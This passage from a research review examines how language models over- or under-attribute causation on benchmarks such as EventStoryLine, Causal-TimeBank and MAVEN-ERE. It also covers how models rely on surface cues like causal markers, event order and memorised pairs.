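With this more lenient score, a model trained on MedCaus, a set of Wikipedia sentences with long annotations, reached 0.85 on Causal-TimeBank, while a model trained on Causal-TimeBank itself reached 0.72. Adding the other datasets to each target's own training data also improved results for all six, by 1% to 5%. These results are not directly comparable with UniCausal's, which appear to show much weaker transfer, because the task is different. Every sentence apparently contains a causal relation, so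 the model has to find the cause and effect but not decide whether a relation exists. Models could therefore transfer well between corpora that disagree on what counts as a cause. The score may also favour models that mark long phrases, as Anuyah and colleagues acknowledge.

They also report that training on implicit examples helped with Causal-TimeBank, because 55% of its sentences are implicit. They call a sentence "implicit" if it does not match the patterns used to build CauseNet. Nearly all the links in Causal-TimeBank have a causal marker, so this finding is about unfamiliar wording rather than causation the reader has to infer.

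PubMedCausal allows a cleaner comparison because the same team labelled both marked and unmarked causation in the same kind of text. PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical papers, found 84% of the passages with at least one explicit relation, but only 50% of those with only implicit relations. The passages with only implicit relations make up 27% of the causal test passages and 55% of the ones the model missed. Passages of more than 85 words make up 6.7% of the test passages and 8.5% of the misses. Including unmarked causation in a scheme can therefore change a score far more than passage length does, at least among passages of two to five sentences.

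To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers could compare two answer keys for the same articles, which none of these transfer studies does. They could use the 47 documents in BECauSE 2.0 that come from the *Wall Street Journal* collection PDTB's annotators labelled. Genre and length would be identical, so any difference in a model's score would come from the schemes or from annotators' errors.

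## How language models score, and why they answer "causal" too often

Language models often label pairs of events as causal when annotators recorded no causal link. Many papers call this over-attribution "causal hallucination". Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) described it in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, and later studies have found it in many other models, though not all.

### GPT-4 on three corpora

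Gao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, without training them or showing them examples. Each prompt gave a sentence and asked whether two of its events were causally related. GPT-4 answered 1,000 questions for each corpus. The rows for a constant answer are calculated from GPT-4's accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs.

| Corpus | Answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
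| EventStoryLine | GPT-3.5-turbo | 27.6% | 80.2% | 41.0% |
| EventStoryLine | GPT-4 | 27.2% | 94.7% | 42.2% |
| EventStoryLine | Always "causal" | 19% | 100% | 32% |
| Causal-TimeBank | GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.9% | 82.6% | 12.8% |
| Causal-TimeBank | GPT-4 | 6.1% | 97.4% | 11.5% |
| Causal-TimeBank | Always "causal" | 4% | 100% | 8% |
| MAVEN-ERE | GPT-3.5-turbo | 19.9% | 85.8% | 32.3% |
| MAVEN-ERE | GPT-4 | 22.5% | 92.4% | 36.2% |
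| MAVEN-ERE | Always "causal" | 17% | 100% | 29% |

GPT-4 found nearly all the causal pairs, but its F1 was only 4 to 11 points higher than it would have been if it had always answered "causal". On Causal-TimeBank, 94% of its "causal" answers were wrong according to the answer key, mainly because so few of the pairs are causal. GPT-4 labelled 61% of the non-causal pairs there as causal, about the same as on EventStoryLine (59%) and MAVEN-ERE (66%).

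BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on each corpus, had a higher F1 on all three, though its lead on Causal-TimeBank is probably overstated. Gao and colleagues report a precision of 41% and an F1 of 43.5% on that corpus, but also that BERT found 46% of the causal pairs and correctly rejected 88% of the others. With 4% of pairs causal, those rates give a precision of about 13% and an F1 of about 21%.

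The wording of the question had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers asked text-davinci-003, an earlier model, about "one-step" causation in EventStoryLine, its accuracy on non-causal pairs rose from 68% to 92%, but its accuracy on causal pairs fell from 74% to 44%. The average of the two fell slightly, so the new wording made the model answer "causal" less often without making it better at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. A prompt based on counterfactuals had the opposite effect, and the model labelled more than 99% of the non-causal pairs as causal.

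### Choosing a cause and judging a single pair

GPT-4 did much better on plausible-choice questions, answering 98.1% of COPA and 84.5% of e-CARE correctly. Gao and colleagues then split each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each alternative. On COPA, GPT-4 accepted 97.9% of the right alternatives but rejected only 38.5% of the wrong ones. On e-CARE, the figures were 84.8% and 57.5%. GPT-4 usually chose the more plausible alternative when given both together, but it often classified both as causal when given each separately.

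Gao and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overestimate models' causal reasoning. However, splitting the multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions also changed the task. One COPA item asks why a man fell unconscious, and the wrong option is that his wallet was stolen. The yes-or-no version asks only whether the two events are causally related, without giving a direction. Falling unconscious could have made the theft easier, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. In another pair, a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and someone adopts various processes "to achieve that". Gao and colleagues count "yes" as an error here, although the goal would count as a cause under BECauSE.

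Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalEval*, measured how far newer models fall behind on CRAB's questions about causal strength compared with short choices. These are accuracies without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| o1 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 99.8% | 79.6% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 84% | 51% |
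| Claude 3.5 | 98% | 72% | 57% |

All of these models except o3-mini answered only 100 questions from each test, so the CRAB scores have a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 could be due to chance, but the drop from COPA to CRAB is too large for that. Models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage on CRAB, even though o3-mini scored 92% on CLadder, a test of formal causal inference. Yu and colleagues list a human score of 98.7% on CRAB. That score is hard to reconcile with the low agreement among the workers who rated CRAB's pairs, so it is a doubtful standard for the models.

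### Reducing over-attribution with examples

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SERE*, tried to reduce over-attribution by giving a model two solved examples with each question, one causal and one non-causal. Their program chose examples that resembled the question in grammar, in how a database of everyday concepts connects the two events, and in the type of causal pattern. The table gives each score, in percent, for the question alone and then with SERE's examples:

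| Corpus | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | GPT-4o-mini | 28.4 → 48.3 | 82.9 → 51.5 | 42.3 → 49.9 |
| EventStoryLine | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.0 → 36.5 | 80.8 → 59.3 | 37.0 → 45.2 |
| Causal-TimeBank | GPT-4o-mini | 5.4 → 13.8 | 80.5 → 36.3 | 10.1 → 20.0 |
| Causal-TimeBank | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.7 → 9.9 | 95.6 → 69.9 | 9.0 → 17.4 |
| MAVEN-ERE | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 → 34.5 | 91.5 → 54.6 | 36.9 → 42.3 |
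| MAVEN-ERE | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 → 29.9 | 95.1 → 60.2 | 34.6 → 39.9 |

Precision rose in every case, but the models missed many more causal pairs. Part of the gain came from having any examples at all. Randomly chosen examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 on EventStoryLine from 42.3% to 46.6%, more than half of the improvement that SERE achieved. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, adding one causal and two non-causal examples cut text-davinci-003's accuracy on non-causal pairs from 68% to 35%.

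The choice of non-causal pairs affected scores far more than the choice of method. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues followed an earlier study that shortened long texts and created non-causal pairs by matching events at random. SERE's precision on Causal-TimeBank was 84.3% and its F1 was 86.8% in this test, whereas the same method had scored 20% on the same corpus before.

### Training small models

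Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, studied two models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. They measure over-attribution as a gap:

gap = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

On EventStoryLine, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right about 95% of causal pairs but only 11% of non-causal ones, a gap of 84 points. Training it on yes-or-no labels only reduced the gap to 67 points. Zhao and Yan had a larger model write out its reasoning, kept the explanations that reached the correct answer, and had Qwen2.5-1.5B rewrite them in its own style. Training it on the rewritten explanations reduced the gap to 6 points.

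A model with a small gap makes errors at similar rates on causal and non-causal pairs, but both rates can be high. After training on EventStoryLine, Qwen's gap on Causal-TimeBank fell from 85 to 11 points, but the model still labelled 39% of the non-causal pairs as causal. Given the numbers of causal and non-causal pairs in the test, its precision rose only from about 4% to 7%.

Zhao and Yan's comparison with GPT-4 also needs a correction. They list GPT-4's average accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs as 51.4%, below their small model's 66.0%. But 51.4% matches GPT-4's overall accuracy in Gao and colleagues' study. The average of its scores on the two kinds of pair is 68%, slightly higher than the small model's.

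Zhao and Yan also tested the trained models by putting the wrong answer in the prompt, such as a statement that a causal pair had no causal relationship. Average accuracy fell by only about three points for both models. The survey by Zhao and colleagues calls this a significant drop in performance, which these figures do not support.

### Models that answer "not causal"

Some models have the opposite bias. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, built test sets from EventStoryLine in which half the pairs were causal. On texts of under 300 words, their results imply the following accuracies:

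| Model | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, further trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 53% |

Qwen2.5-14B often replied that the context was too limited to judge and then answered "non-causal". The researchers checked such cases, found that people could answer correctly from the same text, and concluded that the model lacked causal knowledge. But the model may instead have had the knowledge and answered too cautiously, as the survey suggests by linking such refusals to training that encourages conservative answers.

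The bias can also change with the length of the text and the prompt. In short texts, GPT-3.5-turbo was only 4 points more accurate on causal pairs than on non-causal ones, but in texts of 600 to 1,000 words the gap was 47 points. Asking it to reason step by step reversed the bias on the short texts, making it 47 points more accurate on non-causal pairs.

These larger models were much easier to mislead than Zhao and Yan's trained ones. When the prompt wrongly stated that a causal pair was unrelated, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on causal pairs fell as low as 1%. This may show weak causal knowledge, as the researchers argue, but a model that accepts its user's claims would give the same wrong answers.

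Zhao, Li and colleagues reduced the bias by asking separately whether the earlier event leads to the later one and whether the later one would still happen without it. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B five times each and counted a pair as causal if the later event seemed more likely with the earlier one than without it. On the text-length sets, this raised accuracy from 69.1% for a simple vote to 72.5% and reduced the average gap from 29 points to 12. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) similarly splits the question into time order, necessity and sufficiency, and reports average precision 9.3% above the next-best method that needs no training.

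### A stricter benchmark and the missing newer models

*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on texts from 12 datasets. Its annotators labelled a text causal only if it stated the causal relation as fact. They labelled ambiguous cases non-causal, along with sentences reporting that scientists believe one thing causes another. The researchers kept only items on which all annotators agreed after adjudication.

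The best model at detecting causation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged 49.6%. It scored 66% on single sentences without a causal marker but only 48% on those with one. This may be because the non-causal sentences in the marked group also contain causal words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown". Some smaller models averaged below 5%, possibly because they gave unusable answers or strongly tended to answer "no". The averages combine different kinds of error, so they do not directly measure how often models wrongly answer "causal".

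The newest models tested in these studies date from the first half of 2025. There seem to be no published scores on EventStoryLine, Causal-TimeBank or MAVEN-ERE for the strongest current models, so it is unclear how much they over-attribute causation. Better reasoning might stop a model from reporting causes that aren't there, but it would not show that Causal-TimeBank's annotators ignored causation that the text doesn't explicitly mark.

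### Two explanations for over-attribution

Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate related events with causation because people often write that one event led to another, but rarely that two events had nothing to do with each other. If this association is the main cause, models should answer "causal" too often even when the answer key is complete, and people who re-judge the false positives should mostly agree that they are not causal.

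Training after this first stage may strengthen the habit of answering "causal". Gao and colleagues trained another model, FLAN-T5-Large, on a public set of human preferences between answers. "Yes" appeared about twice as often as "no" in the preferred answers. The model's accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs fell from 19% to 1.5%. But OpenAI's models do not show a consistent effect. Gao and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with further training on human feedback, and it classified 68% of non-causal pairs correctly, compared with 43% for text-davinci-002.

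Incomplete answer keys may also explain the false positives. Researchers usually treat unlinked pairs as negatives, so a model that correctly infers an unmarked relation can be scored as wrong. If missing labels are the main cause, false positives should be most common on Causal-TimeBank, which excludes unmarked relations. They should also fall when a prompt includes the annotation guidelines, and people who recheck them should often judge the pairs to be causal.

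Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Qwen2.5-14B and its retrained version. One answers "causal" too rarely and the other too often, even though they share most of their training text and the researchers scored them against the same answer key. Later training evidently affects how much evidence a model needs before it answers "causal".

### Are false positives most common on Causal-TimeBank?

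Precision cannot answer this question because it depends on how many pairs are causal. A better measure is the share of non-causal pairs that a model labels causal, which follows from the accuracies that Gao and colleagues and Zhao and Yan report:

| Model | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 57% | 58% | 79% |
| text-davinci-003 | 32% | 28% | 46% |
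| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46% | 45% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89% | 91% | 90% |

Causal-TimeBank has the highest rate only for the two smallest models, by a point or two. All four OpenAI models did worst on MAVEN-ERE, even though its answer key includes preconditions and unmarked causation. This is evidence that missing labels are not the main cause.

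Hao and colleagues' results fit the missing-label explanation better. If their tests had the same share of causal pairs as Zhao and Yan's, GPT-4o-mini labelled about 57% of Causal-TimeBank's non-causal pairs as causal, compared with 45% on EventStoryLine. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the estimates are 79% and 55%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of missing labels, because the corpora also differ in subject matter and in how researchers chose the pairs.

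Zhao and Yan trained Qwen on EventStoryLine, whose labels include many unmarked relations, so the trained model should still classify such relations as causal in Causal-TimeBank. Yet Qwen's false positive rate there fell from 91% to 39% after the training. Many of the pairs it had accepted before were therefore probably not causal even by a broad definition, although the trained model also missed more of the real links.

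### Would guidelines or a second look change the result?

No published study seems to have put a causal corpus's guidelines into the prompt and measured the change in false positives. The nearest test is *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?* (2023), in which Peng, Wang and colleagues studied tasks with long annotation manuals. They gave GPT-4 fuller descriptions of the labels in five tasks, none of them about causation. F1 rose from 31.2% to 36.9% on one task and fell slightly on the other four.

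Peng and colleagues also examined GPT-4's errors on seven tasks, including the causal part of MAVEN-ERE. They attributed about 29% of all the errors to misunderstanding the labels and 56% to overlooking details in the text. A clearer definition might prevent errors of the first kind but probably not the second. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may follow a long manual much better.

There also seems to be no study in which people re-judge language models' false positives without knowing the original labels. Gao and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-4's errors on EventStoryLine by type and found that in 45 the model had invented conditions the text did not support. But they treated the original labels as correct, and none of their named error types covers a missing label.

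In an example from Zhao and Yan, a lawyer argued that the actress Lindsay Lohan should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge approved her placement. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered that the argument and the approval were causally related. People would probably reject that answer too, because the text does not say that the judge approved anything.

Caselli and Inel's crowd study allows a rough estimate of how many false positives people might judge correct. The experts seem to have missed about 700 valid pairs in that study, or about 11% of the pairs they left unlinked. GPT-4 labelled 59% of EventStoryLine's unlinked pairs as causal, so even if it found every missed relation, these would make up only about a fifth of its false positives. The share would be higher if the crowd also missed valid pairs.

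Missing labels could matter more on Causal-TimeBank. If its sentences contained as much causation as those in the crowd study, about 29% of the pairs would be causal instead of 4%, and missing labels could explain up to two-fifths of GPT-4's false positives. The real figure is probably lower, since financial news is likely to contain less causation than reports of disasters and shootings. Under the same assumption, a model that identified every causal relation without error would have a precision of only about 14% and an F1 of 24% against the existing labels, which is still well above GPT-4's F1 of 11.5%.

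## Testing whether a model uses causation or surface cues

A model can answer correctly without identifying what caused what if some other feature predicts the labels. Researchers test for this by varying that feature separately from the causal relation. They might remove the word "because" from a passage that still implies the relation, or use the word in a passage that denies it. The most important features to test are causal markers such as "because", the order in which a text mentions events, event pairs that appeared in the training data, and general knowledge that lets the model answer without using the passage.

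### Causal markers

Marker-based answer keys such as Causal-TimeBank's reward a model for noticing words like "because". A model that responds only to such words should also answer "causal" when a sentence denies the causation. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, using sentences from version 2 of the Causal News Corpus. They rewrote about half of the causal sentences by hand so that each one denied the relation. For example, they changed a sentence about workers who had gone on strike "demanding a minimum pay" to say that the workers went on strike "despite demanding" it. Two annotators then labelled every sentence as asserting causation, denying it or doing neither, with a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 300. The resulting Countercausal News Corpus has 3,415 sentences.

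The researchers first trained RoBERTa on the original corpus, which has no label for denials. It classified 50 of 105 denials as causal, compared with 28 of 155 sentences that made no causal claim. After training on the new corpus, it identified 99 of the 105 denials and classified only 3 as causal, though it found slightly fewer of the ordinary causal sentences (56 of 80 instead of 63). RoBERTa could evidently learn to distinguish denials from causal claims, but it had not learned to do so from the original labels. On Causal-TimeBank, classifying a denial as causal might not count as an error, because the guidelines treat a denied claim as a causal construction too.

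Negation words can themselves become a surface cue. In *Shrome at Touché*, Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar (2026) found that words such as "not" and "falsely" appeared with 67.8% of the pairs whose causal link was denied in the validation data, but with only 15.8% of those whose link was asserted. A rule that called a pair denied whenever such a word appeared, and asserted otherwise, would classify about 76% of these pairs correctly. They also trained a simple classifier on weighted word counts to detect sentences that make a causal claim, whether asserted or denied. Its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for always answering "causal".

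They tried to improve their own system by adding 2,433 denials written by GPT-5.4. The system's macro-averaged F1 was 0.90 on the validation data, which they had used to choose between designs, but 0.82 on the hidden test set. The organisers' baseline scored 0.84. Some of the added sentences had the form "A prevents B", which Hagen and colleagues do not count as a denial, so the system may have learned the wrong distinction from them.

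Some markers can also introduce either a cause or an effect. In "He was so big that he fell", his size caused the fall, but in "He was so happy that he went", the going caused the happiness. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) describes a test that adds "not" before "so". "He was not so big that he fell" no longer implies a fall, while "He was not so happy that he went" still suggests that he went. With two of the prompts, all the models tended to answer "yes" regardless of the sentence.

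*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) instead removes world knowledge by using sentences about made-up entities, so a model has to infer how the entities are related from the connective. Thirteen of 17 models scored at least five percentage points above chance on both types of contingency connective, the class that includes "because" and "so". Most models therefore get some causal meaning from the connective, although five points is a small margin. The models did worse on concessive connectives, such as "although".

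The opposite approach is to test texts that have no marker. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalTalk, a corpus of Reddit posts about COVID-19. Experts labelled 1,320 posts by hand and found 600 causal ones, 357 explicit and 243 implicit. DeBERTa, a small model trained on these labels, missed 23 of the 132 causal posts in the test set and labelled 13 of the 132 non-causal posts as causal. Ding and colleagues say the missed posts were typically implicit, but the published counts combine explicit and implicit posts, so they do not show how much harder the implicit ones were. The PubMedCausal paper reports results for explicit and implicit causation separately, and its model missed far more of the implicit cases.

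Models also had to classify each causal post as explicit or implicit. DeBERTa's F1 on this task was only 0.69, although the task should be easy for a model that relies on markers. When experts checked GPT-4o's labels on a larger set, about 90% of its causal/non-causal labels were correct, but only 70% of its explicit/implicit labels were. Some errors came from words that look like causal connectives but have another function in the post, so identifying a word's function is harder than spotting a possible marker.

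*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that F1 was about half as high on the least explicit texts as on the most explicit. In that study, "explicit" means that the text mentions the events in the causal graph, whether or not it uses a marker. The lower score shows that models struggle to supply missing events, which is a different problem from recognising an unmarked relation between two events in the text.

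### Order of mention

Stories such as those in CaTeRS usually mention causes before their effects, so a model can often get the direction of a link right just from the order of mention. Under some answer keys, a model also gets credit for inferring causation from time alone. In one CausalTalk post, the writer started taking vitamin D three months ago and has not had a cold since. The annotators labelled this as implicit causation, with the vitamin preventing colds. The writer seems to suggest this, but the only evidence is that one thing followed the other.

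Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, built a test that separates time from causation. It has 600 pairs of sentences, such as "Martina has been vaccinated" and "Martina has less chance of getting the flu". The researchers joined each pair with four connectives, in both orders, to make 4,800 items:

| Connective | Relation | Which event comes first in time or is the cause? |
|---|---|---|
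| then | Time | The first mentioned |
| after | Time | The second mentioned |
| so | Causation | The first mentioned |
| because | Causation | The second mentioned |

Fifteen native speakers of English rated how acceptable each item was, and the connective with the highest average rating became the right answer. If they found none of the four acceptable, the pair counted as unrelated. To remove other clues, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns, left out causal verbs, and checked that words in the causal pairs were no more strongly associated than words in the other pairs.

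GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, struggled to reach an accuracy of 0.80. A model that always chose "then" would be right on about 31% of the related pairs. The models often confused time with causation, and the order of the events strongly affected their answers. Choosing "so" for two events that merely follow each other is the more serious error, because it adds a causal claim that people did not accept. Choosing "then" when "so" is the best answer can still produce a true statement, as when someone is vaccinated and then has less chance of getting the flu.

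Miliani and colleagues also measured which version of each pair was the most predictable text for the open models. The models were more accurate by this measure than when they answered a prompt, so some of the wrong answers may come from trouble with the question format. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, looked at what models learn from the order of events in training. They invented 100 events with names such as "event1", decided which caused which, and trained Llama 2 on sentences about them. In one experiment, the sentences described only the order of events in time. The researchers then tested whether the model would identify X as the cause of Y, using two wordings:

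| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two kinds of training sentence mean the same thing, yet the results are almost exactly reversed. The model had learned the order of the events' names and very little about time or causation, so it preferred whichever test sentence kept that order. After training on "X preceded Y", it would even choose "X is caused by Y", which makes the later event the cause. The model was not simply treating the first-mentioned event as the cause, because "X is caused by Y" mentions the cause second.

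Larger versions of Llama 2 had the same problem, but including as few as 10% of sentences in the other order greatly reduced it. The models then committed the post hoc fallacy, inferring that X caused Y because X came first. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did this more often than the smallest. Further training that included explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others made the model more cautious, even about pairs the statements did not cover.

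Joshi and colleagues also trained the models on counterfactuals, such as a statement that Y would not have happened without X. On Lewis's account, this is close to saying that X caused Y. The smallest model inferred that X caused Y only 28.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and larger models did no better than guessing. The smallest model did better with time order, recognising in 77% of cases that a later event could not have caused an earlier one. These experiments test what a model learns during training, and do not show that it would make the same mistakes about a passage in its prompt. They also used Llama 2, which is an old model.

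### Memorised pairs

Learning which events tend to cause which helps a model on commonsense tests such as COPA and e-CARE, and the questions may also have been in its training data. EventStoryLine and MAVEN-ERE use articles about real events that many websites cover, so a model may have learned what caused a particular disaster before it is given the article.

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out answers recalled from training data with CausalProbe-2024, a benchmark based on news published after 1 January 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended earlier, between September 2021 for GPT-3.5-turbo and August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus. The benchmark has an easy set, a hard set with misleading causal relations among the options, and a set in which several options may be right. They also used a model's word probabilities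 to estimate whether a text was in its training data, and found that CausalProbe-2024 was less familiar to the models than older tests.

All four models scored much lower on the easy and hard sets than on COPA and e-CARE. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard set, and Llama 2 7B got about half the questions right. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot reason their way to new causal relations.

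That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because besides being newer, the new questions come with a news passage, and the hard set has deliberately misleading options. To isolate memorisation, researchers would need two sets of questions built in the same way, one from news in the models' training data and one from news outside it. CRAB comes closer to this because it uses the same format for all its events, and GPT-4 did better on those from before 2022. CausalProbe-2024 also becomes less useful for this test with newer models, since the training data of a model trained on news from 2024 may include the articles behind its questions.

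Chi and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, noting that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but word order often differs from the order of causes and effects. This explains how a model could pick up misleading patterns, but it does not show that the model must rely on them. Keeping track of what caused what can also help a model predict the next word of a story, whichever event the writer mentions first.

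The Countercausal News Corpus offers more direct evidence of memorisation. Hagen and colleagues trained their first RoBERTa model on data that included the original versions of some sentences, which asserted causation. The model classified 61% of the rewritten versions of these sentences, which denied causation, as causal, compared with 48% of denials that were not in its training data in any form. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted, so learning "A causes B" made it more likely to classify "A does not cause B" as causal.

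A model can also misjudge a pair of events it has never seen, because the two belong to the same topic. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests this by pairing an assertion with a possible reason for it. Models were generally good at rejecting the reason when either statement was false, but had trouble telling whether the reason explained the assertion when both were true and related.

### Answering without the passage

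COPA gives no passage, so a model can only use what it already knows. General knowledge also helps on EventStoryLine, where a model that knows earthquakes kill people can often find the right causal link without following the article. But this knowledge can mislead a model when the usual cause is not the actual one. If a man felt ill and then left, a model may assume that he left because of the illness, even if the passage says that his shift had ended.

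*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed so that models need the passage to identify the cause. The researchers collected cause-and-effect pairs from EventStoryLine, MAVEN-ERE, MECI and WikiWhy, a set of "why" questions based on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model then judged each pair without its passage, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three models said it had no inherent causal link. This filter, a minimum length and a human check together removed more than 90% of the pairs. One remaining passage describes how the band Godflesh missed the first concert of a tour because of permit problems, which a reader couldn't work out from general knowledge about bands.

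Each of the 4,145 passages has three questions with five options. One asks for the cause or effect of an event, another what would happen if someone took a new action, and the third what would have happened if the past had been different. These are the accuracies without worked examples:

| | Cause or effect | New action | Different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
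| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The first column is good evidence that models can find a cause that general knowledge would not suggest. However, the passages often state the relation with a word such as "causing", so the filter removes one shortcut but leaves these words as another. A model with 4 billion parameters did as well on these questions as one with 32 billion, which we would expect if the answer usually requires finding a stated relation.

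Scores in the other two columns fall much further for models than for people. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers to counterfactual questions had no basis in the passage. On questions about causes, its most common mistake was to pick a true but irrelevant detail. Marking the relevant evidence in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points, so part of the difficulty is using the passage.

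Some features of METER make its scores less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and options, and people then edited them. The filter was applied to pairs of events before the questions were written, so it can't rule out guessing from the options. Zhao and colleagues warn in their survey that multiple-choice tests may allow such shortcuts. For EventStoryLine, Li and colleagues treated rising-action events as causes and falling-action events as effects, although those labels describe links between events, not the events themselves. Their human reviewers may have removed the resulting errors.

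### When a cue is part of the task

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the answer key records. Causal-TimeBank's annotators marked the causal relations that writers state, so interpreting "because" correctly is part of the task. COPA tests everyday causal knowledge, such as the fact that a falling hammer can break a toe. Using the same kind of knowledge is a shortcut in METER, where the answer should come from the passage. The order in which a text mentions events can also be legitimate evidence, since a reader can reasonably assume that a simple story tells them in sequence.

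A skilled reader and one who relies on a cue differ in how they handle exceptions. Someone who understands "because" knows that it sometimes introduces evidence rather than a cause, and notices when a sentence denies the causal relation. A benchmark with few exceptions cannot distinguish the two readers, however many questions it has, so 105 denials can be a better test of how a model uses markers like "because" than thousands of ordinary causal sentences.

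People use all of these cues too, and Joshi and colleagues cite psychological research on people who mistake sequence for causation. For some purposes, a model should interpret text as people do. If a friend says "I took the pill and felt better", the friend probably means that the pill helped, and a model that misses this has misunderstood. ExpliCa's answer key consists of people's ratings, so a model that used order exactly as people do would lose no marks. The errors that Miliani and colleagues found are therefore departures from human judgement.

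The objection is weaker when the aim is to find out what happened. The friend might have felt better without the pill, even if many people would credit it. People can also stop relying on a cue when they learn more. In METER, their accuracy was about 5 points lower on questions about what would have happened if the past had been different than on questions about causes, while GPT-5's was 21 points lower. That difference is large, though the human figures come from only five students and 100 passages.

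### Changing one thing at a time

A better test would keep the same two events and change only the marker, the order or the facts. Here is a small set built on the question "Did feeling ill make him leave?":

| What changes | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | He left because he wasn't feeling well. | Yes |
| Order of mention | Because he wasn't feeling well, he left. | Yes |
| Marker denied | He left, but not because he wasn't feeling well. | No |
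| Marker removed, facts support the link | He wasn't feeling well. He told his boss he had to lie down. He left. | Yes |
| Marker removed, facts oppose the link | He wasn't feeling well. He stayed until his shift ended, as always. He left. | No |
| Order in time | He left. An hour later, he wasn't feeling well. | No |

A model that answers "yes" whenever it sees "because" gets four of the six right, as does one that answers "yes" whenever the text mentions the illness first. A model that always answers "yes", since ill people often go home, gets three. One that looks for "because" without "not" in front of it gets five, or 83%, and would seem capable on an ordinary benchmark. All four models would score zero if researchers gave credit only for getting the whole set right.

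The test would need many such sets, with varied wording so that phrases like "as always" do not become new cues. Some sets should use events that rarely go together, so that a model can't rely on general knowledge. The designers would also have to say which definition of causation they use. Under Causal-TimeBank's guidelines, for example, the fourth text would have no causal link.

Several existing benchmarks cover part of this design. ExpliCa varies the marker and the order but not the events or the facts. Balanced COPA changes the facts by giving the same alternatives a new premise, but it has no markers to vary. Each rewritten sentence in the Countercausal News Corpus keeps the identifier of its original, so researchers could pair the two and give credit only when a model gets both right. Some pairs would be imperfect because the rewriting can produce odd claims, such as workers striking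 despite their own demand.

METER keeps the passage fixed and changes the question. Researchers could extend it by also changing the passage while keeping the question and options the same. In the Godflesh example, a second version might say that the band had its permits but its van broke down on the way to the concert. A model that relies on the passage would change its answer.
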